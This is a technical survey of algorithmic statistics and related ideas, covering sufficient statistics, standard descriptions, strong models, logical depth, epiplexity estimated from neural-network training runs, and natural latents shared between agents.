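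The conclusion also holds if x determines θ only partly. The whole process still draws x at random from a simple distribution P, so x is almost certainly typical of P. The optimality deficiency exceeds the randomness deficiency by K(P|x), which is small because it is at most K(P). So P is sufficient for x whether or not anyone can recover θ.

A similar argument works without an explicit parameter. If a model A is a typical member of some simple family of sets, we can take the union of all sets in the family that are about as large as A. Vereshchagin and Shen call this union a lifting. It is a simpler model than A and describes x as briefly. A complex model can therefore be minimal only if it is itself non-stochastic.

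For data from simple random processes, the minimal sufficient statistic thus almost always has a complexity of order log n. The probability that its complexity exceeds a bits is at most 2^−a times a factor polynomial in n. The error terms in the theorems are at least as large as such a model, so the theorems cannot distinguish the minimal model of one ordinary data set from that of another.

### Standard descriptions

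Some strings have complex minimal models, and one construction produces them for every such string. It uses S_m, the set of all strings of complexity at most m. A program can list the members of S_m but cannot determine when the list is complete. Ω_m is the number of strings in S_m.

Ω_m has about m binary digits. It is incompressible because the complete list, which has a complexity of about m, can be computed from it. By the time the list is complete, practically every halting program of up to m bits has stopped. Ω_m is therefore enough to solve the halting problem for programs of about that length.

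To make a model of x, we write Ω_m as a sum of distinct powers of two and cut the list into pieces of those sizes, largest first. If the list had 13 strings, the pieces would contain eight, four and one. The piece that contains x is called the standard description of x for that m. The leading binary digits of Ω_m are enough to find this piece. To find the piece of four in the example, we wait until 12 strings have appeared and keep the last four.

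A piece with 2^j members takes about m − j digits to describe, and giving the position of x in it takes another j bits, for a total of about m bits. So for m = K(x) the piece is a sufficient statistic. The piece is simple if x appears early in the list and complex if x is near the end. Most strings of complexity 500 have almost 2^500 others after them. The stepped string has only about 2^300 after it, and the antistochastic string is almost the last of the strings of complexity at most 400.

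Switching between simple algorithms that list S_m in different orders changes the logarithm of the number of strings after x by at most a constant multiple of log m. The lists for different values of m together determine the whole structure function. At logarithmic precision, x has a model with complexity i and 2^j members exactly when about 2^j or more strings follow x in the list for m = i + j.

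Standard descriptions also explain why non-stochastic strings are so rare, and Vereshchagin and Shen trace this explanation back to Levin. Let k = K(x), and let s be the complexity of the standard description of x for m = k. The string x is stochastic if s is small. If s is large, x contains a lot of information about halting, because we can run the programs until x appears and then know that only about 2^(k−s) strings are still missing. This gives Ω_k to within about 2^(k−s), which is nearly the same as knowing its first s digits.

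A randomised algorithm can obtain information about halting only by luck. Let u be a fixed string, and consider the strings x whose shortest description is at least d bits shorter given u, so that K(x) − K(x|u) ≥ d. A universal machine running on coin tosses is at least about 2^d times as likely to print each of these strings when it has u as input. Their probabilities given u add up to at most one, so without u they add up to at most about 2^−d. If u contains the digits of Ω_n, the machine is therefore no more likely to print a string with s bits of information about halting than to guess s digits of Ω_n by tossing coins.

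### One model for unrelated objects

Suppose A is any model of x, with complexity i and 2^j members. Then, at logarithmic precision, some standard description B is no more complex than A, gives a two-part description of x that is no longer, and has K(B|A) near zero. To find B from A, we generate the list for m = i + j until all members of A have appeared, then take the last complete piece of the right size.

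Suppose that the structure function falls steeply just before it reaches A, as it does at the minimal sufficient statistic of the stepped string. No model noticeably simpler than A can be as good, so B must have about the same complexity as A. Since A contains nearly all the information in B, the chain rule implies that B also contains nearly all the information in A. B contains the same information as Ω_i, because Ω_i and the leading digits of Ω_m that locate B can each be computed from the other.

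So a minimal sufficient statistic of complexity i at a steep drop carries the same information as Ω_i, up to a logarithmic amount. Minimal models at such a drop therefore do well on the agreement test, because two observers who find different ones for the same string can each compute the other's model from their own. They also do well on the data test, since K(A|x) is near zero for every sufficient statistic.

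But the string x does not appear in Ω_i. If two strings have minimal models of equal complexity at steep drops, the models carry the same information, even if the strings have nothing else in common. Vereshchagin and Shen give the example of an old sound recording full of dust and scratches. If its minimal model is complex, the model contains a number about halting programs, and a different recording could yield the same number. They write that this "looks like a failure", because one might hope that the model would contain the original sound and leave the damage to the noise part.

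Counting strings supports the same point. Of the roughly 2^500 strings with a complexity of about 500, about 2^300 have the stepped string's curve. Those 2^300 differ only in their 300 bits of noise, because their 200 bits of model amount to Ω_200 in every case.

The model does describe x in the sense that the information is in the string. Anyone given the stepped string, its complexity and unlimited time could work out which programs of up to about 200 bits halt. Two strings with this curve also can't be independent, because both contain Ω_200 and so share at least about 200 bits. But the model doesn't tell one such string from another, which we would expect an abstraction to do.

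The model is also not unique where the curve falls by only one bit per bit of complexity. For a random string x of n bits, one model contains all n-bit strings with the same first half as x, and another contains all those with the same second half. Both are sufficient, though not minimal, and have a complexity of about n/2. The two halves of x are independent, so neither model helps to compute the other.

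The minimal model is therefore either so simple that its complexity is within the logarithmic error, or complex and made up of information about the halting problem. Random processes with a short description nearly always produce data whose minimal model is simple.

### Two objections to the usual definition

Vereshchagin (2010), in *Algorithmic Minimal Sufficient Statistics*, criticised the definition on other grounds. For some strings, the complexity of a minimal sufficient statistic is not well defined, even roughly. He constructed a two-million-bit string with a complexity of one million bits, whose structure function approaches the sufficiency line so gradually that there is no natural point at which they meet. Ignoring logarithmic terms, each extra bit of tolerance lowers the complexity of the simplest sufficient model by 1,000 bits. A tolerance of 200 bits gives a complexity of 800,000,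 and a tolerance of 500 gives 500,000. The curve has no visible drop, unlike that of the million-bit string that made sophistication unstable.

His other objection applies even to strings with a clear drop. Let y be an antistochastic string of 2k bits with complexity k, and let x be y followed by k bits that are random relative to y. To remove the noise from x, we would keep y and discard the rest. The corresponding model A contains all 3k-bit strings that begin with y. It has complexity k and 2^k members, so it is a minimal sufficient statistic.

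Let B consist of all members of A and every 3k-bit string with complexity below k. B is about as complex as A and less than three times as large, so it is also a minimal sufficient statistic. By the result above, A and B carry the same information. But their structure functions differ when we treat the sets themselves as data. A has the same curve as y, with useful models of intermediate size. B has a much worse curve, because any family of sets that includes B and is noticeably simpler than B must have at least about 2^(2k) members.

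This is because we could use such a family to find a complex string. We discard all sets in the family that are much larger than B. The remaining sets are too few and too small to cover all strings of 3k bits, so they miss at least one. B is one of the remaining sets and contains every string of complexity below k, so the string we find has a complexity of at least k. The family must therefore have a complexity of about k. Two minimal models of one string can thus differ in what structure remains after the noise is removed, although each is easy to compute from the other.

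### Strong models

Both A and B pass the usual test K(A|x) ≈ 0, which allows any short program that computes the model from x, however long it runs and whatever it does on other inputs. Vereshchagin therefore proposed a stricter test. The total conditional complexity CT(A|x) is the length of the shortest program that maps x to A and halts on every input. A is a strong model of x if CT(A|x) is small.

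If short total programs convert x to y and y to x, then x and y have nearly the same structure function. Low ordinary conditional complexity in both directions is not enough, as Watanabe showed by recoding strings into their shortest programs. The shortest program of a non-stochastic string is stochastic, and short total programs preserve stochasticity, so none of them can convert that program back to the string. So we can use short total programs to identify which recodings should leave the structure function unchanged.

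Up to a small change, a model is strong exactly when it belongs to a simple partition, meaning that a short program sorts strings into non-overlapping classes and the model is the class containing x. We get the partition by running the total program on every string and grouping strings that give the same result. Ordinary coarse-graining in physics also uses a partition, but the minimal partial models of Bédard and Bergeron need not belong to a simple one.

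Vereshchagin proves that a strong sufficient statistic has the structure function we would expect of x with the noise removed. This result excludes the model B above. He also gives a proof by Georgij Chelnokov that a minimal sufficient statistic is easy to compute from any strong sufficient statistic that is no larger. The survey by Vereshchagin and Shen extends this to every sufficient statistic. If the minimal statistic is strong, a short total program can do the computation. Someone who has removed only some of the noise from x can therefore remove the rest without going back to x.

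Strength can also distinguish a natural model from a standard description. Milovanov constructed 4k-bit strings whose first half, y, is antistochastic and whose second half is random. The set of all strings that begin with y is a strong, sufficient and minimal model. Every standard description of about the same complexity and size falls short of being strong by an amount that grows in proportion to k.

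This is an improvement, but it does not remove the dilemma. The strong model in Milovanov's example still carries the same information as Ω_k in the ordinary sense, since that result covers every minimal sufficient statistic at a steep drop. We can distinguish the two models only by using a stricter standard for having the same information.

Requiring models to be strong also makes no difference for ordinary data. A simple model is always strong, because a short program can ignore x and print the model. For a string made from a random template, the union of all the sets A_θ is simple, so it is strong as well as sufficient, and the template still counts as noise.

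### Normal and strange strings

A string is normal if its strong models achieve nearly the same structure function as all its models together, and strange otherwise. Stochastic strings are normal, since their simple models are strong and stay strong when we cut them into pieces. Antistochastic strings are normal too. Their best models of *a* bits are the sets of strings that share their first *a* bits.

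Normal strings exist for every possible curve, though the known proof has an error of order √(n log n) instead of log n. For a string of a million bits, the error is a few thousand bits. Under similar error terms, a strong minimal sufficient statistic of a normal string, which is what remains after the noise is removed, is also normal.

A normal string and a strange string can have the same curve. An antistochastic string of 700 bits with complexity 200, followed by 300 random bits, has exactly the curve of the stepped string. This string is normal, and its minimal model is the set of all strings with the same first 700 bits. But Vereshchagin and Shen prove that a strange string with this curve exists. Its minimal sufficient statistic also has 200 bits, but no total program noticeably shorter than 200 bits computes that statistic from the string. If we look only at strong models, the strange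 string appears to be antistochastic, since its curve follows h = 1,000 − a up to a = 500 and then drops to zero.

In 2010, Vereshchagin left open whether every string with a clear minimal sufficient statistic also has a strong one. Strange strings are counterexamples, so requiring statistics to be strong leaves some strings without any satisfactory summary.

Vereshchagin and Shen show that in some sets nearly every member is a strange string. For the stepped string's curve, however, the set has a complexity of about 200 bits. Strange strings are all non-stochastic, so simple random processes hardly ever produce them.

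Their 2016 survey lists several questions about strong models that were then open. One is whether a short total program can always compute a minimal strong sufficient statistic (one such that no other strong sufficient statistic is simpler) from any other strong sufficient statistic. Another is whether two strong sufficient statistics always have a common simplification. They do in some cases. For a random string x of n bits, one model might fix the first half of the bits and another the middle half. Both fix the second quarter, so the set of strings that agree with x on that quarter is a larger strong model that is easy to compute from either.

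### Logical depth

The structure function also measures how long it takes to compute a string from a short description. In his first paper on complexity, in 1965, Kolmogorov announced a study of objects that have short programs but none that finish in a realistic time. He never published the study. In 1988 Charles Bennett introduced logical depth, a related measure of the computational work behind an object. His example was a table of the positions of the moon and planets for a hundred years. The table contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner the work of calculating the later positions. Bennett defined the depth of x as the least time in which a program that is itself almost incompressible can print x.

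To connect depth with models, let K^t(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. We measure time with the busy beaver numbers. B(i) is the largest whole number of complexity at most i, and it is roughly the longest running time of any halting program of up to i bits. Vereshchagin and Shen give the theorem

K^B(i)(x) − K(x) = β_x(i),

up to logarithmic errors in i and in the value. Here K^B(i)(x) is K^t(x) with t = B(i), and β_x(i) is, as before, the least randomness deficiency of x in any model of up to i bits. On this time scale, Bennett's definition gives the same curve.

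Every program that prints the stepped string within B(150) steps is at least about 1,000 bits long, 500 more than the shortest program. A 500-bit program can finish in about B(200) steps. The shortest programs for the random and half-zero strings finish almost at once.

One direction of the proof starts from a model A with complexity i and 2^j members. Every member has a program of about i + j bits. Given A, we can compute how long such programs take to print all the members. That time has a complexity of about i, so it is at most about B(i). For the other direction, we approximate B(i) from below by running programs of up to i bits. The estimate rises at most about 2^i times, and each rise adds a new batch of strings with short enough programs that halt within the new time limit. We can identify the batch containing x with about i bits, so that batch, cut into pieces if it is too large,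 gives a model of x of the right complexity and size.

Busy beaver numbers grow faster than any computable function, so for n-bit strings, B(i) exceeds Ackermann(n) once i is larger than log n by some constant. The theorem therefore covers the objection based on the clocked universal machine as a special case.

The same rapid growth limits what a physical process could do to its initial conditions. Milovanov proved that if x is (α,β)-stochastic and a fixed program turns it into y within B(i) steps, then y is (α′,β)-stochastic, where α′ is the larger of α and i, up to logarithmic terms. For any process that takes fewer than 2^(2^n) steps, i is of order log n, so the process can't turn stochastic initial conditions into a non-stochastic record. Bédard and Bergeron suggested that the universe might have started with the necessary information about halting, but random initial conditions would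 contain s bits of it with a probability of only about 2^−s.

Bennett had much shorter times in mind. He counted the digits of π as deep because computing them takes real work, although a simple program does it in a modest number of steps. That number is negligible on the busy beaver scale, as is the number of steps in any other computation anyone could carry out.

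## What an observer with limited computation can extract

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can tell from coin tosses. Suppose the seed has 256 bits and the output x has a million. The set of all possible outputs is a simple model of x, and picking out x from that set takes only 256 bits, so x is highly regular by Kolmogorov's standard. But someone who has only x and the generator's code might have to try 2^256 seeds to find the right one. The best model available to that person is the set of all million-bit strings, under which x is pure noise.

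Nobody has proved that such generators exist. They exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that counting only programs that finish within a time limit doesn't help, because the short program for x also runs fast; the difficulty lies in finding the seed.

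### Limits on time and memory

The time-bounded complexity K^t(x), introduced earlier with logical depth, depends on the machine more than K(x) does. Vereshchagin and Shen show that the best machine matches any other to within a constant number of bits only if it is allowed more time, by a polynomial factor or power. Unlike K, K^t is computable. They also show that for every computable upper bound on K, some computable time limit gives a bound at least as good. So for any ordinary compressor, some computable time limit makes K^t(x) at most a constant number of bits larger than the compressed length of x.

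*On Algorithmic Statistics for space-bounded algorithms* (Milovanov, 2017) defines the complexity of a string as the length of the shortest program that accepts it and rejects all others, using at most m bits of memory. Similarly, a program describes a set if it accepts exactly the members of that set. Suppose x has complexity k, and let A be the set of all strings with complexity at most k. A program with somewhat more memory can check all the candidate programs one after another, reusing the same space. A therefore takes only about log(k + m) bits to describe, and specifying the position of x in A takes about k bits.

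So every string has a simple model that fits, and no string is non-stochastic. A is the counterpart of the clocked universal machine and contains just as little information about x. It also needs more memory than the programs for x do, so an observer limited to exactly m bits could not use it.

The result is different for polynomial time, where the number of steps may grow only like a fixed power of the input's length. *Stochasticity in Algorithmic Statistics for Polynomial Time* (Milovanov and Vereshchagin, 2017) proposes three definitions of a good explanation. Milovanov's slides on this work use the example of a number x that is a perfect square and has no other special feature. The test "is it a square?" refutes the model "all n-bit numbers" because x passes and almost no other member does. Among 1,000-bit numbers, the proportion of squares is about 2^−500. Under two of the three definitions,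 infinitely many strings have no simple explanation, though almost all the paper's results depend on plausible but unproven assumptions about computation.

### Choosing the model before the data

With a single pseudorandom string, we can always write the seed into the model. Finzi and colleagues prevent this by requiring one model for a random variable X, so that nobody can adapt the model to the seed that happens to come up. A model is a program P that, within T(n) steps, can compute the probability of any n-bit string and can also draw a string with those probabilities. Let P* be the program that minimises

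|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length and E is the average over X. The *epiplexity* of X is S_T(X) = |P*|, and its time-bounded entropy is H_T(X) = E[log 1/P*(X)]. The first is the model part of a two-part description and the second is the noise.

Finzi and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time observer finds almost n bits of entropy in the n-bit output of a pseudorandom generator, and an epiplexity barely above a constant. A fast model that gave the outputs noticeably shorter codewords could be used to distinguish them from coin tosses, since only a few random strings can have short codewords. The Shannon entropy of the output, however, is only the length of the seed.

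The definition handles the example well, but it requires a distribution for X, and the main attraction of Kolmogorov's approach is that it needs none. Someone must again decide what else might have occurred, as with the entropy of a novel. Assuming a distribution is more natural in the applications, where X is a whole data set of many samples from one source.

It is also hard to prove that any source has much epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues show that, if one-way functions exist, epiplexity grows at least like log n for some sequence of sources. Most theorems in this field ignore terms that small, so the evidence for large epiplexity is experimental.

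### What survives of the chain rule

Giving the observer more time never lengthens the best total description, whose length never falls below the Shannon entropy. But the chain rule can fail when time is limited, so the number of bits needed to predict two variables can depend on which is predicted first. Let f be a one-way function that permutes the n-bit strings, let X be a random n-bit string, and let Y = f(X). Predicting X and then Y takes about n bits, because Y is easy to compute from X. Predicting Y and then X takes more, because a fast observer who sees Y cannot recover X. Finzi and colleagues prove that the gap exceeds every fixed multiple of log n.

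Vereshchagin and Shen give a chain rule for time-bounded complexity, but one direction of it allows the running time to grow exponentially with the length of the strings. This exponential increase is unnecessary when memory is limited instead of time.

Recoding the data is safe only if a short, fast program can undo it. The total description then grows by at most about the length of that program, given slightly more time. Reversing the order of the bits meets this condition in both directions. Encryption does not meet it for an observer without the key, so encrypted data can look like noise to that observer and like ordinary text to one who has the key.

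### Families of models

Another way to limit the observer is to restrict the models. Vereshchagin and Shen study families of sets that satisfy three conditions. A program can list the family, the family contains the set of all n-bit strings, and smaller sets from the family can cover any larger one with not many more sets than necessary. The last condition replaces cutting sets into pieces, since the pieces might not belong to the family.

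The main example is the Hamming ball, which consists of all strings that differ from a given centre in at most r places. It is a natural model of a message sent over an unreliable line, where the centre is the message and the flipped bits are the noise. To see that balls can cover all n-bit strings efficiently, suppose each ball has V members and choose n·2^n/V centres at random. The probability that all the balls miss a given string is below 2^−n, so the probability that they miss at least one of the 2^n strings is below 1. Some choice of centres therefore covers every string.

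The slope rule then holds for the restricted structure function. So does the theorem that the height of the curve above the sufficiency line equals the randomness deficiency of the best-fitting model, although its proof has to change. The key step is still to show that a string with 2^k models of complexity at most i has one of complexity about i − k. A program lists the sets and marks each one, as it appears, with probability about n/2^k. It marks about n·2^(i−k) of them, so about i − k bits are enough to name a marked set. If a string has 2^k models, the probability that none of them is marked is below 2^−n. Some marking rule therefore works for every such string, and a program can find one by exhaustive search.

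That search takes exponential memory. In his limited-memory version, Milovanov replaces the random marks with the output of a Nisan-Wigderson pseudorandom generator, whose seeds are short enough to try one by one. This gives the simpler model, but the full theorem about the two deficiencies remains a hypothesis in his paper.

Nearly every curve that obeys the slope rule is still the curve of some string, up to an error of order √(n log n), as for normal strings. However, the link between models and running time has no known counterpart here, and a string's curve can change completely when the family of models changes.

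Among the 1,000-bit strings, a ball of radius 110 has roughly 2^500 members. Vereshchagin and Shen use a construction from the theory of error-correcting codes to find a simple set E, also with about 2^500 members, such that no ball of this radius contains more than 1,000 of them. For a typical member x of E, the set E is a sufficient statistic of almost no complexity. Describing x takes about 500 bits, and any such ball containing x narrows E to at most 1,000 candidates, so the ball itself must have a complexity of about 500 bits. The two-part description using the ball therefore takes about 1,000 bits, twice as many as necessary. If only balls are allowed as models, x has the curve of an antistochastic string.

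The same thing happens to the half-zero string if each model consists of all strings with a given beginning, a family that Milovanov mentions. A model that fixes the first 300 bits has a complexity of 300 and leaves 700 bits to specify the string's position in the model. The curve follows h = 1,000 − a until a = 500 and then drops to zero. If models may fix bits in any positions, the family again includes the string's natural model. Both families satisfy the three conditions, so the theorems don't determine which to use.

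### Compressors, coffee and captions

Finding a simple ball of radius r around x means finding a simple string that differs from x in at most r places. This is lossy compression, and if the differences are errors, it is also denoising. In *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, De Rooij and Vitányi tried this on single objects from several domains, using ordinary data compressors in place of K. The simplified object serves as the model, and the noise is whatever must be added to recover the original. They report good denoising and compression, but the search for simple approximations was slow. An observer with a better compressor or more time could find a different approximation at the same distortion.

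*Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014) simulates cream mixing into coffee on a two-dimensional grid. The idea is that a closed system's entropy keeps rising, while its interesting structure first increases and then disappears. Averaging over small regions gives a coarse picture, which serves as the model, and the fine positions that the averaging discards are the noise. Structure is measured by the complexity of the coarse picture, which is approximated by its compressed size.

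If the particles do not interact, this measure provably never becomes large. In the simulations with interacting particles, it rose to a maximum comparable to the width of the cup and then fell. Aaronson and colleagues left a proof of this behaviour as an open problem.

Observers who average over the same regions and use the same compressor will agree about the coffee, whatever other computations they could perform. An observer with unlimited time might disagree with them. If a pseudorandom generator supplies the random moves, every picture has a short program consisting of the rules, the seed and the number of steps, so the peak would disappear for this observer.

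*Interpretable Measures of Conceptual Similarity by Complexity-Constrained Descriptive Auto-Encoding* (Achille, Ver Steeg and colleagues, 2024) replaces programs with captions to measure how similar two images are. A language model is used to calculate the length of a caption in bits, and an image generator is used to calculate how many more bits the image needs once the caption is known. The caption is the model, and the remaining detail is noise. For each limit on caption length, the method measures how much worse the best caption for one image fits the other. In one example, "Italian car brand" fits a Fiat and a Ferrari equally well, and only a longer caption distinguishes them.

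On standard tests of sentence similarity, the method beat all others that had not been trained on human similarity ratings. On an image test, it also beat CLIP, a widely used model that links images with text. Achille and colleagues argue that any useful notion of shared content needs a strong and somewhat arbitrary restriction on the models allowed, because minimal models among all programs are either trivial or about the halting problem. They do not claim that captions are the right models in any absolute sense. Two observers with different language models could therefore rank the same images differently.

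*Local Compositional Complexity* (Mahon, 2025) defines a score meant to detect whether data could carry a message that people can read. The method searches for the shortest two-part description of the data and takes the length of the part that describes structure as the score. For text, that part contains a codebook of recurring character sequences and a string marking where they occur. The other part supplies the remaining characters. This division differs from that of an algorithmic sufficient statistic because it counts the positions of the patterns as structure.

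Mahon scored the first 7,500 characters of ten Wikipedia articles in each of three languages. English, German and Irish scored high, random text scored zero, and repetitions of a short string scored very low. Mahon also scored 100 images of each type. Photographs scored highest, plain stripes scored lower, and random pixels scored close to zero. Even in the photographs, portion B was about 20 times as long as portion A.

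The method also gave its highest score to the correct layout of the Arecibo message, 1,679 bits that astronomers broadcast into space in the 1970s. The bits form a picture when arranged in 73 rows of 23. The second-highest score went to 77 rows of 22, in which the shapes are slanted but still recognisable.

Mahon chose codebooks with a local, tree-like structure because other kinds of model can give short descriptions to data that look meaningless to people. The score has no proof of correctness, and the search is approximate, so a longer search might find a shorter description and change the score. A pseudorandom text would presumably score zero with these codebooks, however long the search.

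### Estimating epiplexity from a training run

Nobody can search all programs that meet a time limit, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks. Training adjusts a network's numerical weights to predict data, which come in small units called tokens. The loss on a token is log 1/p, where p is the probability the network gave that token.

Their simpler estimate encodes each token with the current network and then trains the network on it. Someone who repeats the same steps can decode all the tokens and ends up with the same trained network. Subtracting the cost of the tokens under the final network leaves an estimate of the bits in the network itself:

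|P| ≈ Σ (log 1/P_i(Z_i) − log 1/P_M(Z_i)),

where Z_i is a token, P_i is the network just before training on it, and P_M is the final network. This is the area between the falling loss curve and its final level. With coin tosses the loss never falls, and with a simple pattern it falls at once, so the area is small in both cases. A long, slow decline gives a large area.

The subtraction relies on the chain rule, which may not hold when computation is limited, so this estimate is not a guaranteed upper bound. A more rigorous method trains a student network on tokens generated by a teacher network. The number of bits needed to encode each token is about equal to the difference between the student's and teacher's predictions, and the sum is the length of an actual code for the student. This method usually takes two to ten times as long as the simpler one. The simpler estimate is typically several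 times larger, but the two methods mostly rank data sets in the same order, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the amounts. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that neither method gives a signal that takes little compute and could be used directly to train a network towards higher epiplexity.

One experiment used cellular automata, rows of cells in which a fixed rule updates each cell from its own state and those of its two neighbours. Networks trained on data sets of 100 million tokens had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, given the starting row. Rules 15, 30 and 54 have equally short programs but gave different results. Rule 15 produces periodic patterns, which the networks learned quickly, so both epiplexity and entropy were low. Under rule 30 the networks made no progress, so the output counted as pure noise. Under rule 54 the loss fell slowly, which gave a high epiplexity.

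The comparison of natural data covered web text, chess games and small images, using networks with up to 160 million weights. The reported amount of data is 5 billion tokens in the main text but 1 billion in a figure caption. Text had the most epiplexity and images had the least. Over 99% of the information in the images counted as random.

The amount also depends on the size of the data set. Suppose that after D tokens the loss is (D/D₀)^−β above its floor, as it roughly is in many training runs. With unlimited computation, the estimated epiplexity of N tokens is then

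β/(1 − β) · D₀^β · N^(1−β).

If β is 0.3, doubling the data raises it by about 60%.

### When a larger budget changes the structure

An observer with more computation usually extracts more structure, but sometimes extracts less. In another experiment with rule 54, epiplexity rose with the compute budget for networks that predicted the final row directly. Finzi and colleagues think these networks were learning the moving patterns that the rule produces and what happens when the patterns collide. Beyond a certain budget, a network that worked through the intermediate steps did better, and the epiplexity suddenly dropped. This network had probably learned the rule itself, which is short but takes many steps to apply.

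Two observers with different amounts of computation may disagree about how much structure there is, and the one with less may find more. An observer with unlimited time could work out the catalogue of patterns from the rule, so the catalogue has low Kolmogorov complexity, however long it is. Epiplexity includes the catalogue's full length, because the observer with less computation needs a version that is ready to use.

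A predictor may also need structure that the process generating the data never used. In a test with rule 30, the network was given a starting row of 32 cells with the first h cells hidden and had to predict the row four steps later. Generating the data requires no guessing, but a good predictor has to infer the hidden cells from the part of the later row it has already been given. Epiplexity rose with h while h was small, and the computation needed to learn the task grew exponentially.

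The order of the data mattered in a chess experiment. One version of each game listed the moves and then the final position, and the other put the final position first. At larger budgets, the position-first version gave more entropy and more epiplexity. Networks trained on it were later better at judging which side was ahead and equally good at chess puzzles. The difference in entropy and epiplexity reflects the family of models as well as the budget, because the networks had to predict each game in the order given. It cannot come from the definition alone. A short, fast program converts either version into the other, so the best total descriptions must be almost equally long.

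Prior knowledge also affects how much an observer can extract. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) considers simulated market crises. An observer who sees only the simulated price paths may have to learn how forced sales and falling prices reinforce each other. Given the simulator's code, the same observer may have almost nothing left to learn, and the epiplexity of the paths can fall sharply.

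## Natural latents: what several random variables share

Two observers with the same data and computing power can still organise what they know in different ways. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out that two theories may agree on every testable prediction and yet have very different internal structures. In practice, though, people mostly understand one another, and small children learn a new word from a handful of examples, so people's concepts must already be similar. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for conditions that guarantee such a match, whether between people from different cultures, an old scientific theory and its successor, or a person and an AI system.

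The theory of natural latents starts from random variables with a probability distribution rather than from a single string, and it does not use description length.

### Two agents with the same predictions

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model that explains two observables, X₁ and X₂, with a latent (unobserved) variable. The two models give the same joint distribution for X₁ and X₂, but Alice's latent may be quite different from Bob's. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

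Suppose a dealer picks one of the four suits at random and then draws a random card of that suit from each of two packs. X₁ is the first card and X₂ the second. Alice explains the matching suits by the dealer's choice of suit, so the suit is her latent. Bob believes that the dealer draws the first card from the whole of one pack and then a random card of the same suit from the other, so his latent is the first card. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two cards. Bob's latent determines Alice's, but hers does not determine his, because each suit has 13 cards.

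### Mediation and redundancy

A latent Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once Λ is known. Any information that one observable carries about the other must then pass through Λ. To measure how far a latent falls short of this, Wentworth and Lorell use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q),

which is the average number of bits wasted by encoding data from P with the best code for Q. The mediation error compares the true distribution with one in which the observables are independent given Λ:

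D(P(X₁,X₂,Λ) ‖ P(Λ)P(X₁|Λ)P(X₂|Λ)) = I(X₁;X₂|Λ).

A latent is redundant if each observable alone determines it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. In the approximate version, the conditional entropies H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂) only have to be small, and the redundancy error is the larger of the two.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The table compares four candidates in the card game, in bits.

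| Latent | Entropy | Mediation error | Redundancy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| The colour (red or black) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The suit | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The first card | 5.7 | 0 | 3.7 |

Only the suit is a natural latent. The colour omits part of what the cards share, since two red cards are also either both hearts or both diamonds. The first card includes its rank, which has nothing to do with the second card.

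### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

The main theorem concerns two latents over the same observables. If Λ mediates and Λ′ is redundant, then Λ′ is a function of Λ.

To prove this for two observables, we can fix a value of Λ. X₁ and X₂ are then independent, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). But these two functions are always equal, because both give Λ′. Independent variables that are always equal must be constant, since otherwise they would sometimes take different values. So each value of Λ allows only one value of Λ′.

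The approximate version takes a few lines of algebra. Wentworth and Lorell prove it with diagrams of the dependencies between variables, while *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives an algebraic proof using entropy and mutual information. We can start by splitting the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once Λ is known:

H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁,Λ).

The last term is at most H(Λ′|X₁). The mutual information cannot fall if we add X₂ to Λ′, so by the chain rule

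I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) ≤ I(X₂;X₁|Λ) + I(Λ′;X₁|X₂,Λ).

The last term here is at most H(Λ′|X₂). Putting these together gives

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂).

The uncertainty about Λ′ is therefore at most the mediation error of Λ plus twice the redundancy error of Λ′.

### Smallest, largest and unique

A natural latent is redundant, so every mediator determines it. This makes it the smallest mediator, the counterpart of Fisher's minimal sufficient statistic. A natural latent is also a mediator, so it determines every redundant variable and is the largest of them. In the card game, the first card (a mediator) determines the suit (the natural latent), and the suit determines the colour (a redundant variable).

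If two latents are natural, each determines the other. They may use different labels, such as suit names for one agent and numbers for the other, but they contain the same information. Natural latents therefore pass the agreement test, with conditional entropy in place of conditional complexity. If the latents are only approximately natural, each has small entropy given the other.

This also answers Alice's question. If her latent is natural and Bob's latent mediates between the same observables, then hers is a function of his, even if his is not natural.

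The converse also holds. Suppose Alice's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂ and is a function of every mediator Bob could use. Bob could use X₁ itself, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁, and he could use X₂ for the same reason. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which makes it redundant and hence natural. The assumption that her latent mediates is necessary, because a constant is a function of every mediator but need not mediate.

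The converse relies on Bob making the strange choice to store all of X₁, which explains hardly anything. If we knew that Bob used a more compact latent, Alice might be able to translate a latent that is not natural. Naturality is necessary for a guarantee that covers every possible Bob, but two actual people might understand each other without it.

Wentworth and Lorell also suggest why different minds might arrive at natural latents. A system that predicts some observables from others through a narrow channel would save space by keeping only the smallest mediator. A system that has to handle the loss of individual inputs would tend to track whatever is redundant. They offer both points as intuitions and do not prove that learning leads to natural latents.

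### The median of 1,000 coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the main theorem numerically with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The observables are two batches of 1,000 flips of this coin. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias is an exact mediator. The redundant variable is the median of the first batch, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often.

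The first batch determines its own median exactly. The second batch nearly always determines it too, except when the bias is close to 1/2. Adding up the probabilities for all 1,001² combinations of head counts gives a redundancy error of 0.058 bits. As a rough check, the median is uncertain by about one bit when the bias is within 0.03 of 1/2, and that range contains 6% of the prior probability, which gives about 0.06 bits.

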